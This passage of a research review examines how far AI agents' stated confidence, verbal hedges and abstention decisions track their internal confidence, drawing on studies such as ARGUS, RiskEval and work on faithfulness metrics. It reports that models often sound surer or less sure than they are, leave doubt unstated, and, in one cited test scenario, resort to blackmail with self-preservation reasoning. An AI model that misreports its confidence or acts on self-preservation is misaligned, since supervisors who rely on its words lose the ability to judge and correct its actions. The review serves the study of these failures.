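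Stated confidence came first in 6 of the 12 combinations. One of these, GPT-5.4 on UI-Vision, was nearly a tie. Kumar and colleagues report that the gap between first and second place is statistically significant in every case, but their test treats 50 splits of the same clicks as separate evidence. The splits overlap heavily, so small differences look more certain than they are.

The confidence stated with the click had an average AUROC of 0.684 for the closed models and 0.597 for the two general open models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that frontier models may be better at judging themselves. However, Gemini averaged 0.825, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.673 and Sonnet 0.553. Without Gemini, the closed models would average 0.613, barely above the open ones.

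Much therefore depends on Gemini's results, which are strange. Its AUROC of 0.966 on ScreenSpot-V2 is the highest in the benchmark, but only 44.7% of its clicks there were correct, compared with 88.3% for the small Qwen model. On UI-Vision, Gemini got 44.4% right and the small Qwen model got 15.2%. Since Gemini was about equally accurate on both sets, even though UI-Vision is harder, its errors on ScreenSpot-V2 probably have some cause other than difficulty.

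Gemini's stated confidence on ScreenSpot-V2 fell into two groups. In 125 responses it averaged about 94%, and 95.2% of the clicks were right. In the other 148 it was zero, and 2.0% of the clicks were right. Kumar and colleagues consider this a genuine signal because the two groups closely match the correct and incorrect clicks.

According to the notes on the interfaces, Gemini omitted the confidence number in about half of its calls. In about a tenth of the calls with a click, it gave one coordinate as a fraction and the other on a scale up to 1,000, and the parser rejected these responses. Such rejections could also explain why only 273 of the 300 items had scores. But if half the confidence numbers were missing as well, far fewer than 273 items should have had scores.

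Perhaps the omissions occurred mainly on the other datasets, or the analysis treated a missing number as zero confidence, though the paper says that missing numbers stayed missing. If they were treated as zero, the AUROC partly measures whether Gemini followed the required format. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.959 for the number Gemini gave in a second turn, which makes it more likely that Gemini's confidence really does distinguish correct clicks from incorrect ones. But in that turn, Gemini might have given badly formatted clicks zero confidence because of their format. I would be surprised if 0.966 were a good guide to how well Gemini judges ordinary clicks.

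At the other extreme, the confidence Sonnet stated with its click on OSWorld-G had an AUROC of 0.478, meaning it tended to be slightly less confident in right clicks than in wrong ones. Asking for confidence in a second turn raised this to 0.549. On ScreenSpot-V2, stated confidence ranked first with only 0.648, because every agreement score was at or below about 0.5. Sonnet presumably gave almost the same position each time, even when it was wrong, so agreement could not distinguish right clicks from wrong ones.

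Five samples may also be too few to measure agreement. *SafeGround* (2026) uses the spatial spread of repeated clicks and reports that it separated right from wrong clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro better than existing baselines did. Kumar and colleagues left this measure out of their main comparison because it works best with at least ten samples, so ARGUS may understate how well repeated clicks can show whether a click is right.

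The researchers also limited the closed models to one response and no tools, so that every vendor was treated alike. GPT-5.4 got 36.7% of ScreenSpot-Pro right this way, compared with 85.4% when it can repeatedly crop and zoom. An agent with those tools makes different mistakes, and its stated confidence may predict them better or worse.

### From one model to another

A developer who can't read a closed model's hidden states might hope to test doubt scores on an open model and then use the winner. ARGUS suggests that this won't work. Kumar and colleagues ranked the scores in each combination and correlated the rankings, so that 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

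| What changes | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The dataset, with the same open model | 0.79 |
| The open model, with the same dataset | 0.69 |
| From the large Qwen model to a closed model, with the same dataset | 0.08 |

The last row uses only the eight shared scores, but their small number doesn't explain the collapse, because the open models' rankings of the same eight still had an average correlation of 0.616 with one another. The correlations with closed models ranged from −0.76 for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-G to 0.88 for Sonnet on UI-Vision. A developer therefore needs some labelled clicks from the closed model itself to find out whether its stated confidence is worth using.

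Averaging two scores beat the best single score in only 10 of 36 attempts for the closed models and 19 of 64 for the open models. Some of the pairs combined a stated confidence number with token probability or agreement.

The best score also depends on the supervisor's goal, so a probe that is best at spotting wrong clicks may not be best at identifying the worst ones. When wrong clicks are ranked by how far they land from the target, relative to the target's size, hidden-state scores lead in only 4 of the 16 open combinations. Scores based on token probabilities or repeated clicks usually do better. Among the closed models, stated confidence leads in 5 of 12 combinations.

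Kumar and colleagues also drew a disc around each click, large enough to contain the centre of the target 90% of the time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the discs for the open agents needed radii of 833 to 1,547 pixels. Even the smallest of these discs has about a quarter of the area of a 4K screen. Varying the radius with the doubt score reduced it from 1,469 to 1,076 pixels for UI-TARS, but a disc that size still has room for hundreds of icons. Good ranking evidently isn't enough to identify the control the agent should have clicked.

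### Confidence above accuracy

AUROC doesn't measure whether confidence scores are too high. ARGUS calculates calibration error, but only after using labelled clicks to convert each score into a probability, so that error doesn't show how far off the agents' original scores were.

Before introducing a training method, *HyperClick* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested several general models and UI-TARS agents on ScreenSpot-Pro and compared their accuracy with two kinds of confidence: the probability of the coordinate tokens and the number the model stated. Both kinds of confidence were higher than accuracy.

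For stated confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.631 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.589 for UI-TARS-7B and 0.481 for the newer UI-TARS-1.5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 26.8% of the clicks right, and UI-TARS-7B got 35.7%. If a model's stated confidence was too high throughout, its ECE is the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. Average stated confidence would then be about 90% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 95% for UI-TARS-7B.

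The wording of the request may have contributed. The UI-TARS agents follow general instructions poorly, so Zhang and colleagues let them click first, then asked in a second turn for only a number from 0 to 1. Training mostly on clicks does little to teach an agent what such a number should mean.

Together, the two studies indicate that token probabilities and stated confidence are both too high, but that token probabilities still rank clicks fairly well. In ARGUS, the best token-probability score for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro had an AUROC of 0.780, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of at most 0.582. With a few hundred labelled clicks, a developer can learn that "95%" from this agent means something like 40%. That correction makes stated confidence more accurate on average, but it can't separate right clicks from wrong ones if the agent says "95%" before both.

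### What a click in the right box leaves open

All of these tests score a click by where it lands, not by what the control does. If the instruction described the film icon by its appearance, a click on it would count as correct even if the icon deleted the footage. A probe trained on such labels would learn to give that click a low doubt score, and an agent that said it was 99% sure would be scored well for its confidence.

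UI-Vision comes closest to addressing the missing question, because some of its instructions describe a control by its function. To follow "compress the media", the agent has to know or guess which icon does that. But ARGUS doesn't report results for these instructions separately, so its total combines errors from misunderstood icons with errors from badly aimed clicks.

Both studies also asked for a number, and neither scored the hedges an agent wrote unprompted in its reasoning, such as "probably the compress icon". The weak results for requested numbers are a reason to be wary of such hedges, but the hedges could still be informative. An agent may answer "95%" out of habit whenever it is asked for a figure, yet write "probably" more often about icons it doesn't recognise.

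## Whether hedges about a control are faithful

When the agent in the video editor writes "This icon probably compresses the media", the hedge is faithful if it conveys as much doubt as the agent's internal confidence indicates. Researchers have applied the standard score for this to trivia answers and long reasoning traces, but not to software. A search of preprints from June 2025 onward found no study that scores the hedges computer-use agents write about controls. What we know about such hedges is therefore inferred from studies of text models.

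### The faithfulness score

The score comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They split a response into assertions and give each one two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is how certain the assertion sounds, and internal confidence is how sure the model appears to be of it. The score is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

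Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the assertion after seeing only the response. Another model, Gemini Ultra, estimated it from a prompt with worked examples. To check these estimates, the researchers added hedges to 100 answers and compared Gemini Ultra's scores with the probabilities people gave the same phrases in a survey. The two generally agreed.

The model answered the same question 20 more times, and the judge checked whether each new answer contradicted the original. Internal confidence was the share that did not. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" don't contradict each other, so extra detail doesn't lower the score.

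Suppose the judge gives "This icon probably compresses the media" a decisiveness of 0.65. A developer samples 20 new readings of the icon. Seven match the claim and 13 contradict it, and in most of those 13 the icon deletes the media. Internal confidence is 7/20 = 0.35, so the agent sounded more confident than it was, and the score is 1 − |0.65 − 0.35| = 0.70.

Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of confidence, with a standard error of about 0.11 here. An agent whose words exactly matched a true confidence of 0.35 would still score about 0.91 on average, because the estimate would usually be too high or too low.

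### Judging how certain a sentence sounds

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) adapted the score to reasoning traces, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. One example in their prompt gives a sentence with "probably" a decisiveness of 0.689. The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.88 for short hedged answers but only 0.63 for longer passages.

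They rate each step of the trace as a whole instead of extracting its assertions, which could misrate an agent's thoughts. "This icon probably compresses the media, so I'll click it" combines a hedged claim with a firm plan, and the plan may raise the rating. Their prompt also rates a question 0.011 and the phrase "not enough information" 1.0. By those examples, "Is it an archive or a bin?" would count as extreme doubt, while "There's not enough information to tell what this icon does" would count as complete certainty. Yona and colleagues had avoided this problem by excluding responses that gave no answer. An evaluator of agents would do better to extract the claim about the control and count refusals to guess separately, since refusing to guess is the clearest way an agent can express doubt.

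Human raters also have to decide what counts as a hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* used three levels, and the middle one covered both plain statements and those with "likely", so "This is likely the compress icon" wouldn't count as hedged. The two raters at first agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring again.

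The stakes can also change what a hedge conveys. Ulmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. People may therefore read "this possibly deletes the footage" as more likely than "this possibly mutes the preview", and a judge that scores only the hedging word would miss the difference.

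### Why the plain average misleads

Suppose an agent always sounds 0.95 sure. Its internal confidence is 0.95 on 90% of steps and 0.25 on the rest. It scores 1.00 on the first group and 0.30 on the second, so its average is

0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.93

The agent has never adjusted its wording, yet it looks almost perfectly faithful because it is usually sure and a warning would matter at only a tenth of the steps.

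Yona and colleagues therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which averages the score within each band of internal confidence, then averages those results with equal weight. The agent has two confidence levels, so with one band for each, its cMFG is (1.00 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.65.

The actual measure, cMFG, uses ten confidence bands, and many models leave some of them empty. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), filling the empty bands with 0.5 penalises a model for having a narrow range of confidence. A perfectly faithful agent whose confidence always lay between 0.6 and 1.0 would score 1.0 in four bands and 0.5 in the six empty ones, for a cMFG of 0.70.

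A revised version, cMFG\*, covers only the range of confidence the model uses. It sorts the examples by internal confidence, divides them into equal-sized groups and weights each group by the width of its confidence range. The perfectly faithful agent would then score 1.0. The agent that always sounds 0.95 sure would still score 0.65, which is reasonable.

Neither version reliably exposes an agent whose hedges never vary. Yona and colleagues treat a cMFG of 0.5 as the baseline for words that ignore internal confidence, and an agent that always sounds completely certain does score 0.5. But if an agent always sounds d sure, its cMFG is

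1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] ÷ 2

when confidence is spread evenly within the bands. An agent that writes "probably" about every icon, with a decisiveness of 0.69, would score about 0.71. With cMFG\* the problem can be worse. If internal confidence ranges evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, an agent that always sounds 0.8 sure scores 0.90. An evaluator should therefore also report the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence, since constant wording can't produce one.

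### What text models score

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on factual questions. When not asked to express uncertainty, the models never hedged, and their cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt told them to hedge uncertain answers, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on questions about obscure people and works, and GPT-4 reached 0.63 on the same questions when it was also given examples. Every other result was below 0.60. Even in the two best cases, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with internal confidence.

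*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, May 2026) states that state-of-the-art models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. This range appears in an appendix summarising the 2024 method and matches the 2024 results almost exactly, so it is weak evidence about newer models. An agent that wrote "probably" every time would score above this range.

All these scores assume that models use hedging words as people do. A model might write "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence is 90%, which would mislead a new reader but could be useful to someone who had learned how the model uses the word. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of text questions. They measured a model's internal confidence by the agreement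 between repeated samples, then averaged it, for each hedging word, over the sentences that contained the word.

The averages for different words were close together, so a model's choice of word revealed little about its confidence. The averages also shifted between tasks. For GPT-5, a word's average in one set of questions predicted the confidence behind new sentences with an error of 0.11 in the same set and 0.26 in other sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its words were also among the least distinct, which makes consistency easier to achieve.

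Most models ranked their words in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as one of the words. Without it, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. If agents behave similarly, a supervisor can learn more from whether the agent hedged about the icon than from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

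Training on reasoning traces can make a model hedge more without making it less confident. Gani and colleagues compared two small models with versions further trained on long worked solutions to maths and science problems. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's average decisiveness on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.959 to 0.584, while its internal confidence, measured from token probabilities and hidden states, rose slightly from 0.911 to 0.925. The model had picked up hesitation and self-correction, and its cMFG\* fell from 0.884 to 0.642.

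Asking reasoning models for faithful hedges didn't help much either. Two such prompts left average cMFG\* almost unchanged, although they made the answers more accurate.

### Four combinations at the icon

An agent may or may not voice doubt, and its internal confidence may be high or low. The table gives the faithfulness score for each case, taking a plain statement as fully decisive:

| Thought | All 20 readings agree | 7 of 20 readings agree |
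|---|---|---|
| "This icon probably compresses the media" | Unneeded hedge: 0.65 | Real but understated doubt: 0.70 |
| "This icon compresses the media" | Matching certainty: 1.00 | Unvoiced doubt: 0.35 |

The two hedged cases get nearly the same score, although the agent sounds less sure than it is in one and surer than it is in the other. An evaluator who keeps the sign of the gap between stated and internal confidence can tell them apart, but a supervisor who reads only the thought can't, because the sentence is the same in both.

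Unstated doubt about what a control does is the most worrying mismatch, because nothing in the agent's text would prompt anyone to check. Sampling the agent's response several times would reveal the doubt. An unneeded hedge interrupts the user, and if such hedges are frequent, users may learn to ignore all hedges. An agent that is certain and says so is faithful even if it is wrong about what the icon does.

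The mismatch between how sure a model sounds and how sure it is internally seems to vary with the setting. In the short answers that Yona and colleagues studied, models mostly didn't express their doubt. In the reasoning traces that Gani and colleagues studied, the model was more often surer than it sounded, according to two of the three internal measures. A computer-use agent's thought is short like an answer but comes before the action like a reasoning trace, so we can't infer from either result which mismatch to expect.

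*Wrong with Confidence* provides some indirect evidence that models have doubts they don't voice. The study removed a key detail from factual questions, for instance by asking about "this chief" without naming Geronimo, so a model that answered had to guess who was meant. But models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had no access to token probabilities, so they couldn't check whether removing the detail had lowered internal confidence.

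### What a "probably" might be

If a hedge reports internal doubt, its strength should follow the agent's internal confidence from icon to icon, even among icons that look equally unfamiliar. Liu and Cohan found some support for this by comparing hedging words according to the model's average internal confidence when it used them. The certainty people read into a word tended to be closer to the model's internal confidence for words with a low average than for words with a high average. They suggest that models, regardless of their internal confidence, may use the high-average words automatically, and that the low-average words are more often genuine hedges.

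A hedge could also be a habit of style. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that a model may learn a rule such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare, without using its internal state. The retrained Qwen model fits this reading well, because its wording became much more hesitant while its measured confidence hardly changed.

The agent may also add the hedge after it has settled on an action, since a model can commit to a move before its text states one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests for early commitment by replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis and checking whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the model could have reached the answer without the written reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) similarly found that in a test scenario where models resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect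 on the decision, although they read like the reason for it.

Written reasoning can steer an action. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) altered the reasoning of navigation models without changing the camera image or the instructions. One version kept the description of the scene accurate and reversed only the direction in the conclusion. The models' decisions and planned paths got much worse. But a hedge such as "probably" may have much less influence than the rest of the sentence because, unlike a direction, it doesn't specify what to do next.

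These readings can overlap. An agent may be fully committed to clicking the film icon and still report accurately that it doesn't know what the icon does. An agent that writes "probably" out of habit can also match its internal confidence by luck, if it meets a run of icons it is about 70% sure of. So a high faithfulness score can't prove that the agent is reporting its confidence when it hedges.

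### The verdict depends on the yardstick

Gani and colleagues measured internal confidence in three ways on the same traces. The first combines token probabilities with hidden states and carries some confidence over from earlier steps. The second, DeepConf, measures how strongly the model favours its top candidates for each token. The third resamples a step ten times and counts how many resamples are consistent with the original.

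On AIME mathematics problems, a small DeepSeek model had an average decisiveness of 0.834. Its average internal confidence was 0.763 on the hidden-state measure, 0.734 on resampling and 0.909 on DeepConf. So on average, the model sounded more confident than it was by the first two measures and less confident than it was by the third. Across models and tasks, the step-by-step correlation with decisiveness was 0.445 for DeepConf and 0.163 for resampling.

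Part of the disagreement depends on how the confidence score is scaled. DeepConf's raw score has no upper limit, so the researchers divide it by 8 and cap it at 1 to make it comparable with decisiveness. They chose 8 based on the range of scores in early experiments. A raw score of 6.4 becomes 0.80, but with a divisor of 10 it would be 0.64. A "probably" scored at 0.69 would therefore understate the agent's internal confidence with the first divisor and slightly overstate it with the second.

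The same thing can happen at the icon. These invented readings all belong to a single thought with a decisiveness of 0.65:

| Internal measure | Confidence | Verdict on "probably" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 new readings of the icon | 0.35 | Sounds too sure |
| P(True) for "this icon compresses the media" | 0.68 | About right |
| Probability of the click, given the thought | 0.95 | Sounds too doubtful |

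The click probability measures what the agent will do, so it is the wrong measure for a hedge about what the icon does. Choosing between the other two measures is harder, but new readings of the icon seem closer to the hedge's purpose, which is to warn that the agent might have said something else.

Even then, the result depends on where the resampling starts. Gani and colleagues keep all the earlier steps and resample only what follows. If the agent has already written that the picture shows film going into an archive box, it will conclude in nearly every continuation that the icon means "compress". A developer who resamples from the screenshot will also find the runs in which the agent interprets the picture as a bin.

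### A test with real controls

In ARGUS, Kumar and colleagues asked for confidence numbers about clicks, and *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* checks whether a thought matches the action. These are the closest existing studies on interfaces, but neither tests whether hedges about a control are faithful. A direct test would need an unfamiliar program, several internal measures and a way to change the hedge.

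Researchers could build a video editor and choose what its icons do. The film icon would compress the media in one copy and delete it in another, but the screenshots would be identical. Knowing the true functions would let the researchers measure calibration on the same hedges and distinguish an agent that misreports its confidence from one that accurately reports misplaced confidence. They should also vary the clues to each icon's function, by adding tooltips or moving an icon next to Export, so that the agent is sure of some icons and unsure of others. Otherwise, there would be too few low-confidence cases for cMFG.

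The agent would carry out ordinary tasks without being asked to state its confidence, since asking could change how it writes. A judge would extract each claim about a control and rate how decisive it is, and people would check a sample. To measure internal confidence, the researchers would resample the agent's reading of the control from the screenshot, compare the probabilities of words such as "compress" and "delete", compute P(True), and train a probe. If the hedges report internal confidence, they should vary with these measures even when icons look equally unfamiliar, whereas if they are habits, they should vary with surface features, such as a missing label, even when the measures stay the same.

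To find out whether the hedge affects the action, the researchers would cut the thought just after the claim, before "so I'll click it", because those words almost settle the click. They would then make one of these changes and let the agent continue many times from each version:

- remove "probably";
- insert a sentence of doubt into a thought that had none;
- make a neutral change, such as "button" for "icon", as a control.

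The outcome is how often the agent clicks, checks a tooltip or asks the user. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses a similar design for text models. It inserts a hint at the start of the reasoning and keeps the question the same, so any systematic change in the answers can be traced to the hint.

How the inserted doubt is written affects the result. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences, some expressing doubt, into reasoning that was leading towards blackmail or whistleblowing. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces barely changed the final decisions. The effects were much larger when the researchers resampled the model at that point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning. A test with handwritten doubt could therefore lead researchers to conclude wrongly that hedges don't matter. But an agent that is very sure of an icon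 may never produce a sentence of doubt about it, so resampling would leave those cases untested.

Removing a hedge is no simpler, because the agent may express the same doubt again in the next sentence. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing one step of a long reasoning chain rarely had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. An agent's one-sentence thought has less redundancy, so removing "probably" from it may be a fairer test.

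Automatic parsing of agents' thoughts also needs checking. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studied text agents in a card game and found that a free-text parser overstated mismatches between conclusion and action about tenfold. The agents mentioned several possible moves in passing, and the parser often picked the wrong one as the conclusion. A parser could easily make the same mistake with a thought such as "It could be a delete icon, but it's probably compress."

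A hedge could be faithful to the agent's internal confidence even if removing it leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. If removing it makes the agent click more often, the hedge does affect the action, but it might still be a habit unrelated to how sure the agent is. Telling these cases apart requires both comparing hedges with internal confidence and testing what happens when they are removed.

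## Whether agents act on their doubt

Even when an agent's stated doubt about the film icon matches its internal confidence, the doubt protects the footage only if the agent acts on it, by looking for a tooltip or asking the user instead of clicking. Two studies from 2026 suggest opposite answers about whether models use their confidence this way. Models in one study stated doubt but answered anyway, while in the other, confidence largely determined whether they abstained. Both studies used text questions and did not test computer use.

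### Answering whatever the penalty

In January 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, introduced RiskEval, a test in which the prompt tells the model what a mistake will cost. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining scores zero. If the model's confidence is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × λ

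This is above zero only when c is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for 10 and about 99% for 100.

Suppose the penalty is 10 and the model states a confidence of 0.7. Answering has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the model should abstain, which scores 0.

Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer as high as 100, but the models still answered nearly every question. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is very hard; GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science; and GSM8K, which covers school maths. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer had a negligible effect.

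Stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, and it shouldn't have, because the chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on the penalty for a wrong one. The penalty should have changed only the decision whether to answer. Wang and colleagues, however, describe the unchanged confidence as a lack of cost-awareness.

They then replaced the models' own decisions with an outside rule that abstained whenever the stated confidence was below the threshold. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's normalized utility (its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty) from −0.537 to −0.087. All ten models in the comparison improved.

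The gain is weaker evidence for the quality of stated confidence than it looks. The models got most of these questions wrong, so almost any rule that made them abstain more often would have helped, even abstaining at random. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which is higher than any of the ten scored even with the rule. GPT-5-nano, whose stated confidence averaged only 51%, scored −0.004, presumably because the rule made it abstain nearly every time.

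### Confidence that decides when to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. (Kumaran also led the study of how models compute stated confidence.) They put 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. The experiment had four phases:

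1. The model chose one of the four answers and couldn't abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of its choice, rescaled to match success rates, and asked for its confidence in a separate prompt.
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining, and a warning to be careful.
3. The researchers altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B to raise or lower its confidence and counted how often it abstained.
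4. The prompt told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given percentage, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence from the first phase was about 77%. The threshold was gradual, as ten more points of confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by only about 12 points. Still, confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text.

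GPT-4o skipped more than half of the questions in the second phase, but this improved its accuracy only slightly. It answered 63.7% of all the questions correctly in the first phase and 69.1% of those it chose to answer in the second.

To steer Gemma, the researchers compared its hidden states on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with those on 25 questions where the preference was slight. They then added the difference to its hidden states on new questions or subtracted it from them. At the strongest settings, Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it, compared with 28.2% without steering.

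Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it stopped abstaining by definition once an answer became more probable than "abstain". The proposed cause is therefore very close to the result it is meant to explain. They also chose the 50 questions partly by the probability of abstaining. The experiment firmly establishes that intervening inside the model can make it abstain more or less, but it is weaker evidence that the intervention works by changing the model's confidence in the answer.

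More surprisingly, stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after the analysis controlled for output probability, although it was a poorer guide to which answers were right. The two measures correlated only loosely, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Whatever a model draws on when it states its confidence thus seems to have some bearing on its decision to abstain. However, this evidence is correlational, and the steering experiment used output probabilities, so nobody has shown that changing a model's stated confidence would change its decision.

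In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more as the required confidence rose, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time, even if the prompt told it to abstain only when its confidence was below 46%.

### How both results can hold

A model could abstain whenever its confidence is below 40%, whatever the stakes. Kumaran and colleagues would correctly find that confidence governs its abstention, and Wang and colleagues would also be right that it ignores the penalty. An agent like this would apply the same threshold to an icon that might delete the footage as to one that might mute the preview.

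The models did change their thresholds in the fourth phase, which complicates this explanation. But the prompt in that phase gave them the threshold as a percentage. In RiskEval they had to work out that a ten-point penalty calls for 91% confidence, even with the added instruction. A model may be able to follow a stated threshold without being able to work one out from a penalty.

The prompts also differed in how strongly they encouraged caution, which seems to matter a great deal. With the fourth-phase prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the required confidence reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 new versions of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second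 phase. Llama, and Gemma with the original prompt, look much like the models in RiskEval. The second position therefore holds for models that a prompt has already led to abstain fairly often.

The tasks also differed. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a single digit with no reasoning, while RiskEval included reasoning models and much harder questions. A model that has reasoned its way to a conclusion may have little doubt left when it has to choose.

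The two studies also measured belief differently, one mainly from output probabilities and the other only from the model's words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal probability may fit its decision to answer better than its stated confidence does. If so, a model that states 70% and answers anyway is acting on its internal confidence and misreporting it. Whether the model misreports its confidence or fails to act on it, a supervisor who reads only its words would be misled.

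The studies suggest that models have a usable confidence signal, but that how readily they answer depends more on the wording of the prompt than on the consequences of a mistake. All the models tested are old by now. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest in RiskEval, Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025.

### A convincing display

Besides a question, an agent usually sees other material, such as search results, a dashboard or a screen. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, August 2026) tested whether such material makes models more willing to act on questions nobody can answer. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, played an analyst whose client asked whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web or decline. Price movements over such a short period are close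 to coin flips, so the study counts declining as correct.

The models answered 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% with two recent prices, and 54.0% with a full panel of technical indicators. Yet the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

Aggarwal then tested whether the panel's information or merely its appearance made the difference. On 24 other market questions, the models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. The rate was 38.3% when the full panel's indicators came from the wrong date, and 36.8% when everything except the asset's name was false. A full panel therefore made the models readier to answer whether or not its contents were true. The models could not have detected the substitution, so the experiment doesn't test whether they spot bad data. (The paper's summary describes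 24.5% as the rate with no panel, but the method section lists a price, a recent change and two indicators in that condition.)

Models varied widely around these averages. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 4.2% of the time with the short panel, 62.5% with the full one and 70.8% with the false indicators. The other two Claude models also responded strongly to what they were shown. Four models never answered, although one of them mostly gave output that the parser couldn't read. Three answered nearly every time, whatever they were shown.

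The study counts an answer of "52%" as a failure, a commitment to the unknowable, even though it gives the client almost exactly the right degree of doubt. When Aggarwal counted only answers at least 15 points away from 50%, the failure rate with the full panel in the main experiment fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the answers therefore expressed doubt. They still had no value to the client, because they predicted outcomes slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

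Results were more encouraging when Aggarwal told the models to classify each question as predictable or not before deciding what to do. With the full panel, they labelled the questions unpredictable 90% of the time and rarely went on to answer those. The overall rate of answering fell from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%. Classifying first puts the model's judgement into the text, where it can influence the decision. It may also signal that declining is acceptable.

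A tooltip in a video editor can sound official without explaining what a button does. "Smart Media Optimizer," for example, leaves it unclear whether the film icon compresses the footage or removes media the project doesn't use. No one has tested whether such a tooltip would also make an agent more likely to click.

### Reading the need for a tool

Aggarwal cites an earlier study, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), that found a similar gap between what a model registers and what it does. The study examined whether text agents use tools only when they need them. The arithmetic tasks ranged from 20 + 20 to multiplications with trillions, and the factual questions ranged from the capital of France to facts about invented places that no model could have learned. The researchers had each model attempt every task without a tool and labelled the tool necessary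 wherever the model failed.

They trained a probe on 900 of these tasks to predict the label from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On 2,250 other tasks, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The models' behaviour distinguished between the tasks much less well. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could have solved most of them without tools.

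Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's response, which was either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a statement that it needed one. This reduced tool calls by 38% on average across the models and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models already represent internally when they need a tool. But the probe's labels came from the models' own failures, so it may just have learned to associate long numbers with failure. To check this, the researchers trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At one setting, the second probe led to 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 tool calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.456 for the original. The original was somewhat better, but the researchers acknowledge that it may still rely on superficial signs of difficulty.

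Asking the models directly whether they could solve a task without tools also revealed more than their tool calls did, and much of what the probe could read. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers used the probability the model gave to answering "No" to choose the opening sentence. At about 0.76 calls per task, this gave 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% with the probe.

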